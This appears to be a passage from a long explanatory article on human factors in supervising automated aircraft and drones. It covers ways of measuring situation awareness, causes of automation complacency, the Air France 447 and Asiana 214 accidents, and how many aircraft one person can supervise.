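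These figures favour SAGAT, but nearly all the supporting evidence comes from reviews by its inventor. The underlying studies are by many researchers, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. Accounts of what the reviews found also differ. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, concluded that the two methods predict performance equally well, whereas *Measuring Situation Awareness* says SAGAT predicts it better.

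Both methods depend on good questions. If nobody thought to ask about closed vertiports, a participant who had overlooked the closure could get full marks. A question can also remind participants of something they had forgotten, which changes the awareness it was meant to measure. SAGAT also requires pausing the task, which is impossible with a real drone in flight. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that interruptions also make SAGAT hard to use in real traffic.

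### Asking people to rate themselves

Letting people judge their own awareness is much easier. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate ten items after a task. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as how complex and changeable it was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare mental capacity. Three concern understanding, including how much information the person had and how good it was. The score is understanding plus supply minus demand.

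A weakness of self-ratings is that people can't report what they don't know they missed. A supervisor who never saw the notice closing the second vertiport may remember the flight as calm and think they understood it well. A colleague who did see the notice will probably remember a more complex situation. Because higher reported demand reduces the score, the better-informed supervisor may get the lower one. People can also rate their awareness higher after a good outcome, even if they were just lucky.

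According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no statistically significant correlation. In one study that asked people to answer questions and say how sure they were, those with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. SART therefore seems to measure confidence more than knowledge. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside knowledge, because supervisors can look up something they know is unclear but probably won't check something they are wrongly certain about.

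Workload scales are self-ratings too, but people are in a better position to judge their own effort. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. In the full version, the person also compares these six factors in all fifteen possible pairs and picks the one in each that contributed more to the workload. If they pick mental demand five times, its rating gets a third of the weight in the total score. This weighting adapts the scale to the task, but the total alone may not show whether a supervisor was rushed or frustrated.

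The Bedford scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, rates workload with a single number from 1 to 10. The pilot answers whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without a reduction. The answers lead to a small group of ratings that describe how much capacity the pilot had left for other tasks. This is useful to ask a supervisor who might have to deal with a second alert. The scale is quick, but it doesn't identify what used up the capacity, and people can misjudge how much they had left if nothing tested it.

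High workload often harms situation awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. Low workload doesn't guarantee good awareness either, since a bored supervisor may have stopped looking.

### The vibrating vest

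Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether vibration could add to or replace what a remote supervisor sees. Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

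Participants did this with camera views alone, with a vibrating vest and the screens switched off, and with both. Each person completed three trials in each of the six combinations and filled in SART and NASA-TLX after every trial.

The drone trials with cameras alone provide a worked example of SART. On a ten-point scale, the average ratings were 4.30 for each understanding item, 5.09 for each supply item and 5.76 for each demand item:

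(3 × 4.30) + (4 × 5.09) − (3 × 5.76) = 12.90 + 20.36 − 17.28 = 15.98

If every item runs from 1 to 10, the lowest possible score is −23 and the highest is 67. The averages were:

| Measure | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| SART, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

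Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. Both vest conditions gave significantly higher SART scores than cameras alone, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. On the understanding items, only the combination of vest and cameras was significantly better than cameras alone. The vest appears to have helped more with the drone than with the car, but that difference was not significant.

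Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone can sustain awareness as well as vibration and vision together, without adding workload. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People with blank screens rated their awareness higher than people who could see the traffic, so the ratings should be checked against what participants actually knew. They reported the number, position and order of the hazards, but the paper gives no accuracy scores for those reports. The vest may have improved what people knew, or it may only have made them more confident. In the experiment, it vibrated for the approaching vehicles and nothing else, but a real detection system might miss vehicles or give false alarms.

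The finding that workload did not differ significantly between the three interfaces is also uncertain, because by the researchers' own calculation the study had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The comparison between car and drone was not a pure test of ground against air, because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone but only 8 positions around the car, and the vest used a more complicated code for the drone.

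In all six conditions, people who reported more workload also gave higher ratings for demand, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. The researchers take this as a sign that awareness and workload draw on the same attention. A simpler explanation is that each person filled in two questionnaires in a row about how demanding the task had been.

### Reading awareness from the body

If sensors could estimate situation awareness directly, researchers would not need to freeze a simulation or rely on self-ratings. A machine might also be able to detect when its supervisor had lost track and change its display. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested how well sensors can estimate awareness in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. They fitted 31 people with two kinds of brain activity sensor, and with sensors for eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The participants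 then spent 24 minutes on a NASA test that simulates several pilot tasks at once, including tuning radios, watching an autopilot and keeping fuel tanks at the right level.

The researchers froze the task twelve times. Each time, they asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, from a bank of 91 derived by goal-directed task analysis. For the fuel tanks, a perception question might be whether a pump was on, an understanding question whether the tank was filling, and a projection question whether it would fall below its limit within 30 seconds. Questions about the lunch drone's battery could follow the same pattern. The average score was 4.87 out of 6 at each level, but guessing alone would give about 3.

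They then used the sensor data to predict the scores on trials not used to train the model. On their scale, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The basic model reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for understanding, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Combining a separate prediction from each sensor raised these to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. With only brain waves and eye tracking, the result for the total score was 0.48. The researchers also shuffled the scores among the trials 50 times, and none of the models trained on shuffled scores did as well as the real ones.

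So the signals contain some information about awareness, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it is enough for operational use, and the test was fairly easy. It used new trials from people whose other trials were in the training data, so the results don't show that the model would work on a new supervisor. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so a score in the test set could share answers with scores in the training set, which probably made prediction easier.

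Even a better model would have trouble detecting that a supervisor who is alert and looking at the right part of the screen has misunderstood the situation. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at the battery gauge, but not what they concluded from it or whether they confused one drone with another. There are also smaller practical problems. The brain-wave sensors took a long time to fit and are sensitive to movement, and a supervisor would have to accept being monitored through a whole shift.

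### Is situation awareness a cause or a label?

All of these methods depend on situation awareness being a real thing that can be measured. Billings had doubts about this, and warned against using situation awareness to explain errors because the explanation tends to be circular. For example, a supervisor is said to have missed a failing battery because they had lost situation awareness, and the evidence that they had lost it is that they missed the battery.

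Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized concepts of this kind more broadly, with complacency as their main example. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people apply them too widely. They proposed studying what people do and paying less attention to unobservable states of mind. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness can be measured and is distinct from performance. For example, a supervisor can know that the battery is failing and still choose the wrong vertiport, or be unaware of the failure and still get the aircraft down safely because of a tailwind.

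The correlations between awareness and performance support part of each position. Endsley's 2019 analysis found high average correlations, but it included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed 38 of the same papers. Including all 241 reported results lowered the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29. A wider analysis of 678 results from 77 papers (Bakdash, 2021) found an average of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderately positive.

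Situation awareness and performance don't match closely enough to be two names for the same thing. The circularity objection therefore fails against studies that measure what people know separately from how well they perform. It still holds against an accident report that infers the loss of awareness from the accident. Such a report would be more useful if it identified what the supervisor didn't know and recorded whether that information was on the screen, how long it had been there and what else needed attention at the time.

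But a correlation of 0.26 means that differences in measured awareness account for only about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. Crude measures and small samples may hide a stronger link, and a correlation can't show which causes which. Knowledge probably affects individual decisions, since a supervisor who doesn't know that a vertiport is closed has no reason to avoid it. But with a correlation this weak, a higher awareness score doesn't prove that a design is safer. A company testing a new battery display should also count how many simulated drones land with less than their reserve charge.

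## Why do people lose track of automation that usually works?

Suppose the battery service has been right on 400 deliveries in a row. On the next one, a faulty sensor reports more charge than the battery holds, so the lunch drone's cell on the dashboard stays green. A separate voltage reading on the screen shows the problem, but the supervisor takes four minutes to react. At least five different problems could explain the delay, and a remedy for one may not fix another, even though an investigator might call any of them complacency.

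| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Why the supervisor misses the low voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Attention weakens during a long watch in which little happens | Looks at the screen but no longer takes it in |
| Complacency | A person with other work checks reliable automation less often | Is busy with another drone |
| Automation bias | The person accepts the machine's cue, or skips a check because the machine raised no alarm | Sees the green cell and looks no further |
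| Mode confusion | The person misreads which mode is active, and so what the machine will do next | Thinks the drone will divert by itself, though that function is off |
| Skill decay | Unused skills and knowledge fade | Sees the voltage but has forgotten what it implies |

### Too little to see, or too much else to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Norman Mackworth's finding that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do this monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm stops working. Requiring people to log the readings doesn't solve this problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

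People become complacent about automation only when they have another task besides monitoring it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the alternating one.

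When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very well, however reliable the routine was, so half an hour of watching wasn't enough by itself to cause the problem. Steering and managing fuel drew their attention away, and they had little reason to check a routine that performed consistently. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so predictability may matter as well as reliability. These were short sessions on a desktop simulation, and a supervisor's eight-hour shift could easily add a vigilance problem.

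Some of this neglect is sensible. If the battery service goes wrong once in 10,000 flights and a proper check takes 20 seconds, a supervisor who checks every flight spends about 55 hours for each error found. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without working out how often an ideal operator would have looked. By that standard, the supervisor who missed the bad sensor may have been checking about as often as they should and been unlucky.

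People also seem to be poor judges of how far their attention has slipped. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than drivers with their hands on the wheel, yet overestimated their situation awareness and their readiness to respond. Driving differs from supervising drones, but a drone supervisor's sense of being alert is probably unreliable too.

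Automation bias differs from complacency in that the person does look, but then accepts the machine's answer. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students an aid that monitored gauges for them. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students who had the same gauges but no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other gauges contradicted it.

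According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals.

Mode confusion can happen even to someone paying full attention. A mode is a set of rules that the automation follows until a person or an event switches it to another mode, and the same button may do different things in different modes. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that the interface often fails to show crews what the automatic flight system is doing. In some of these cases, the automation worked as its designers intended.

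### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper centres on skill decay, mostly in process plants but with some examples from the cockpit. After designers automate the easy parts of a job, the operator still has to monitor the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation. Taking over requires manual skills, knowledge of how the process behaves, and awareness of its current state. People get all three from doing the routine work, which is now automated.

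Manual skill fades without practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and makes it oscillate, then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the system. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a drone supervisor with a twenty-second countdown has no time to do this.

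The timing makes this worse, because operators usually take over when something is already wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter load than average, and are likely to have neither. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The flight coordinators in the FAA's draft drone rule would be one such generation, since many may never have flown anything by hand. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone, may require the most spending on training, although companies probably feel the least need to spend there.

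Later evidence supports her on knowledge more than on hand skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a supervisor's judgement about batteries and alternatives may fade faster than the ability to press the right button.

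### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, described what happened next in its 2012 final report.

| Time (UTC) | What the automation did | What the cockpit displayed | What the crew understood |
|---|---|---|---|
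| 02:10:05 | After ice crystals blocked the speed probes, the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls dropped to a mode without stall protection | Disconnection warnings and a sudden fall in indicated speed, but no message that the speeds disagreed | That they had lost their speed readings. They did not begin the procedure for this |
| Next 45 seconds | It no longer prevented an excessive climb, and the flying pilot pulled the nose up by hand | A climb of nearly 3,000 feet. Steering bars came and went, at times calling for nose up | The other pilot saw the climb and told him to descend |
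| From 02:10:51 | It gave a warning but no protection as the aircraft stalled | A stall warning for 54 seconds | Neither pilot mentioned a stall |
| From about 02:11:40 | The computers rejected the airflow readings because the measured speed was so low | The warning stopped, though the aircraft was still stalled, and at times returned when the nose came down | The captain, now back, could not work out what was happening either |

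The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, and everyone on board died. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute of the disconnection, so for most of the descent the pilots' main problem was making sense of the data they had. The stall warning made this harder because it could start when a pilot made a correct input and stop when he made a wrong one.

Skill decay only partly explains this accident, though people often cite it as an example. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable speed readings or manual handling at high altitude, so they are unlikely to have lost those skills through disuse. The sudden handover also left them no time to build the picture that Bainbridge described. The investigators examined other flights that lost their speed readings in a similar way, and those crews kept control, so the handover made a disaster possible but not inevitable.

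### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, was approaching San Francisco in good weather with working instruments. The crew were flying a visual approach because the runway's electronic glide path was out of service. The captain at the controls was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report in 2014.

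| Height | What the automation did | What the cockpit displayed | What the crew understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 feet | The pilot selected a mode that he expected to bring the aircraft down. It began to climb, because the altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet | The new mode and rising thrust | The pilot saw that the aircraft was not descending. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle |
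| Moments later | The autothrottle changed to a "hold" mode, in which it did not control speed | The word HOLD on the mode display | The pilot believed the autothrottle was still looking after the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change |
| Below 500 feet | The engines stayed at idle | Speed falling below the 137-knot target, and runway lights showing that the aircraft was too low | The crew continued the approach |
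| 200 to 100 feet | The autothrottle still added no power | A low-speed alert about 11 seconds before impact | The crew recognised that they were low and slow, but tried to climb away too late |

The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's handling of the approach and their poor monitoring of speed. The NTSB also criticised how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described the automation, and found that the airline's policy did little to encourage flying by hand.

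The autothrottle did not break. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, classify the accident both as a case of unexpected or hidden modes and as a case of automation working as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. Complacency also contributed, because a pilot who expects the autothrottle to hold the speed has less reason to check it, and one word on a display was a weak cue to do so.

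### When automation hides the problem

Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend is visible until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge called this camouflage. In a headwind, for example, a drone's autopilot could add motor power to hold the planned speed, and the drone's progress on the map would look normal while the battery drained faster than expected.

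A US safety committee gave private pilots a similar warning in November 2026. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee linked reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. An autopilot may hold height or heading while ice builds up, the fuel goes out of balance or a sensor gives bad data. Some autopilots on light aircraft can't relate the aircraft's position to the terrain.

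The committee estimates that general aviation has about 40 terrain accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. More than three-quarters happen in daylight. In a study of 41 accidents, 11 involved pilots flying by visual rules who continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 were fatal, and six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. These figures describe terrain accidents in general, and the warning does not include an estimate of automation's share.

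The FAA's *CFIT/Automation Overreliance*, last updated in February 2022, already listed reliance on automation as a precursor to controlled flight into terrain, while crediting better technology with a dramatic fall in the number of these accidents. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's *Avoiding Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* schedules an education campaign for November 2026, so the warning was probably not a response to a sudden rise. The advice is still reasonable: pilots should know the autopilot's limits, know how to disconnect it quickly, and fly by hand regularly.

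### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose track because the machine does the work, a machine that does more should leave them worse off when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

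Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of 1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
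| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, but only the benefit to routine performance is well established. The significance tests were one-tailed, which means they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the results for breakdowns and for situation awareness would both have missed the standard threshold for statistical significance. Most of the participants were students.

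The researchers also analyzed six experiments that compared automation of information with automation of decisions or actions. Here the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, so the sharpest harm seemed to come when automation took over decisions or actions. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so the finding is best treated as a strong lead.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with eight licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews ran plant procedures with four degrees of automation, one of them manual. They first spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system, in which one valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the same system into use again. Each time, the crew had to find the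 problem and close a different valve to stop the leak.

More automation did not significantly change workload or the crews' handling of the fault, and situation awareness went up. Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The stuck valve was a fault in the plant, while the automated procedure system kept working. A more capable aid might well help people manage a plant fault.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important. It did not ask what the readings were.
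- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation.
- Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off.

Endsley later joined the criticism. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, she objected that operators answered the awareness questions only after the scenario, when hindsight could help them, and had no competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the crews dealt with several accumulating problems at once, and that the stuck valve recurred throughout the scenario. On sample size, they had added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, though that figure depends on the effect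 size they assumed.

The objection to the awareness measure seems right. A supervisor can know that battery charge matters without knowing that this battery is at 30 per cent, and would need to know the current charge to save the drone. The reported rise in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence. The lack of any effect on performance is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the idea that more automation always makes people worse at handling faults. It is less informative about what happens when the automation itself gives a wrong answer.

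In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could use experimental data to predict task performance in a reasonably complex system. If they're right, a drone company can't learn much from their own result either. A remote supervisor may resemble the laboratory participants more than the nuclear crews. The supervisor often works alone, has several simple tasks competing for attention, and might need only five hours of recent experience under the draft US rule. The lumberjack effect is therefore a sensible working assumption for drone fleets, though nobody has properly tested it there.

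Researchers on both sides want experiments to use more realistic failures. Most make the automation fail at random and at a fixed rate. The psychologist Shayne Loft, whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote, says this gives participants little chance to learn when the automation is likely to be wrong, whereas operators in the field often learn this. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving experiments and found only two that used a systemic failure, such as a bad sensor misleading software that otherwise works. The lunch drone's false charge reading is a failure of this kind.

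### What helps

**Automating information more than decisions** has the best support from the pooled experiments, with the reservations above. For the lunch drone, the software would calculate when the nearer vertiport goes out of reach and leave the choice of landing site to the supervisor. This makes routine work somewhat slower, and it only works when there is time to choose. Bainbridge accepted that failures lasting a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and thought nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

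**Active involvement** means the person still does part of the task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots working this way responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than under manual control. The person's part must require some thought, though, because a supervisor who approves 60 diversions a day may soon approve them without thinking.

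Handing an automated task back to people for a while can help them notice when the automation later fails. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in much the same flight simulation as the 1993 study. Participants who took over the automated monitoring task for ten minutes detected more failures after the automation resumed than people who had never taken it over. The experiment did not show how long the benefit would last over weeks of work. A drone company could try this by having supervisors choose the diversion themselves on a few flights each shift. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people attentive, because operators would stop trusting it, much as they do after many false alerts.

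**Manual practice** is the most common advice, and both airline accidents support it, but its effect on accident rates is unknown. Hand-flying is also of little use to someone who supervises drones through a touchscreen. Casner's results suggest practising the thinking instead. For example, an operator could switch off the predictions on a simulator and work out which of four drones will run short first. Bainbridge added that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

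Letting people experience a failure during training seems to do more than telling them to stay alert, which does little. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked the automation more carefully afterwards, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis later. The obvious response to mode confusion is to display modes more clearly and explain what the machine is doing, although Skraaning and Jamieson think enthusiasm for such transparency exceeds the evidence for it.

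Any of these can backfire. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem bigger, to training, procedures and design. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. A compulsory voltage check on every drone could likewise worsen the performance of a supervisor with eight of them, and the checks would interfere most during the busiest minutes of the shift.

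## How many aircraft can one person supervise?

The number depends mostly on how long each aircraft can go without attention and how long the supervisor takes to deal with it when it needs help. One person could supervise dozens of delivery drones that seldom need help. One company is testing three aircraft per supervisor for air taxis that require the supervisor to talk to air traffic controllers.

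### The simplest estimate

The usual formula comes from research on ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking and therefore hard to time.)

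Each robot takes up a fraction of the user's time, equal to the interaction time divided by the whole cycle of neglect and interaction. Turning that fraction upside down gives the number of robots that would fill the user's time completely:

Aircraft per person = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Say a drone can fly for 9 minutes without attention and then needs 3 minutes of it. The formula gives 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 drones. The supervisor attends to drone A until minute 3, B until minute 6, C until minute 9 and D until minute 12. By then A has flown unattended for 9 minutes and needs attention again. With a fifth drone, A would have to wait another 3 minutes.

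Neglect time and interaction time both depend on more than the drone itself. Olsen and Goodrich expect neglect time to fall as the task gets more complex, so a drone that can fly alone for nine minutes on a calm day may manage only four in gusts and heavy traffic. A user who distrusts the robot will also step in sooner than necessary. Interaction time tends to grow with the size of the fleet, because the user has to remember what each robot was doing. Slowing a robot down can improve the ratio of the two times without improving the service, because a slower robot takes longer to reach a point where it needs help.

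### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

The simple estimate leaves no slack. Four drones would keep the supervisor busy for the whole shift, and each would have to need help just as the supervisor finished with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three drones would take 75 per cent of this supervisor's time, so by that standard the limit is two.

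Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the formula. A drone may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another, or it may wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both kinds of wait go below the line:

Aircraft per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Waiting time in each cycle | Calculation | Aircraft per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 ÷ 3 + 1 | 4 |
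| 1 minute in a queue | 9 ÷ 4 + 1 | 3.25, so 3 |
| 1 minute in a queue and 2 minutes unnoticed | 9 ÷ 6 + 1 | 2.5, so 2 |

This version counts waiting time as work for the supervisor, although a supervisor who hasn't noticed a failing drone may be doing nothing. The formula is better read as a penalty for leaving aircraft in trouble, and Cummings and Mitchell describe its result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. The formula also needs new data for each fleet size, because drones that wait one minute on average in a fleet of four will wait longer in a fleet of ten.

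To measure the waits, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones through two 30-minute strike missions. Three people used each of four versions of the planning display, which ranged from a plain table to one that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Interaction averaged 82 seconds, while drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds unnoticed. In the busier mission, unnoticed waits made up 72 per cent of the total. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 per cent with the most automated display, and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

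One of the others highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and drones waited longer for operators in the busier mission.

Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. The researchers counted a drone as unnoticed whenever it needed help and the person was inactive, so the count may include times when the person was thinking. The missions also ran several times faster than real time. Even so, most of the lost capacity came from people not knowing that a drone needed them, and faster command entry wouldn't have recovered much of it.

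### When every aircraft needs help at once

Both formulas use averages, which are reliable only if the drones need help at different times. A worn battery affects one drone, but a thunderstorm, a failed ground antenna or closed airspace affects all of them. If each of four drones had an independent 1 in 100 chance of needing help in a given ten minutes, all four would need it together about once in 100 million such periods, whereas an ordinary summer thunderstorm could make all four need help at once.

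Suppose a storm reaches all four drones, and each needs two minutes of the supervisor's attention. Drone D is low on charge and can wait only five minutes before someone starts to deal with it, while the others can wait ten.

| Drone | Supervisor starts | Supervisor finishes | Longest it can wait | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 min | 2 min | 10 min | Yes |
| B | 2 min | 4 min | 10 min | Yes |
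| C | 4 min | 6 min | 10 min | Yes |
| D | 6 min | 8 min | 5 min | No, one minute late |

The supervisor reached a drone too late, even though they will have worked for only eight minutes of the hour if nothing else happens. That 13 per cent load is far below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer.

Taking D before C would have solved the problem, but the supervisor would have had to know by minute 4 that D was more urgent. A display that sorts the drones by time remaining would help. If all four could wait only five minutes, no order would let the supervisor reach them all in time. One person could then handle at most 5 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3.5, or three drones. This is the capacity formula with neglect time replaced by the time a drone can safely wait. A company should calculate both limits and staff for the lower one.

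A supervisor can send a single command to the whole fleet, such as "return to base", so that drones don't have to wait for individual instructions. They may still have to wait to land if, for example, four arrive at a vertiport with two pads. The command cannot reach the drones if the radio link has failed, and when the link returns, the supervisor will have to review several changed flights at once.

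### Three air taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area

On 15 July 2026, the Boeing subsidiary Wisk announced that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor on the ground managed three autonomous aircraft. The exercise linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a NASA airport control tower simulator at the nearby Ames Research Center (Wisk, 2026). The simulated aircraft flew set routes under instrument flight rules between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, among conventional traffic.

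Air traffic controllers used their existing tools and procedures and talked to Wisk's supervisors. Wisk and NASA devised the scenarios together, including routine flights and contingencies. The teams measured how quickly people responded to communications, how long tasks were delayed, situation awareness, and workload on the NASA-TLX and Bedford scales. NASA is studying remote supervision partly because of growing demand for air cargo, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots, according to *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026).

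These are sensible things to measure, and including controllers makes the test more realistic than most. But Wisk's announcement gives no results, such as response times, awareness scores or workload ratings, and doesn't say how many supervisors or runs there were. Neither Wisk nor NASA appears to have published this information since. Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, but completing the exercise shows only that the teams could connect the equipment and run the scenarios, not that the ratio is safe.

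Even if the teams had done 30 contingency runs without a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as about one in ten. It would be more informative to see the slowest responses, which scenarios produced them, and how the same supervisors performed with one aircraft.

Other work on larger aircraft suggests a number close to three. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. It describes a simulated wildfire near Sisters, Oregon, where one person oversees four large uncrewed aircraft that drop fire retardant. A consultant who attended a presentation on tests at NASA's Langley Research Center told Aerospace America that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". Politowicz, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the results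 might not apply to every type of operation.

### Seventy-six delivery drones

Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing tested a much higher ratio. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six of Wing's pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas–Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions. The first session averaged about 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the number of launch sites, and the second averaged 76. In each session, crewed aircraft approached the area twice, once singly and once as a pair, and the weather turned bad near the end.

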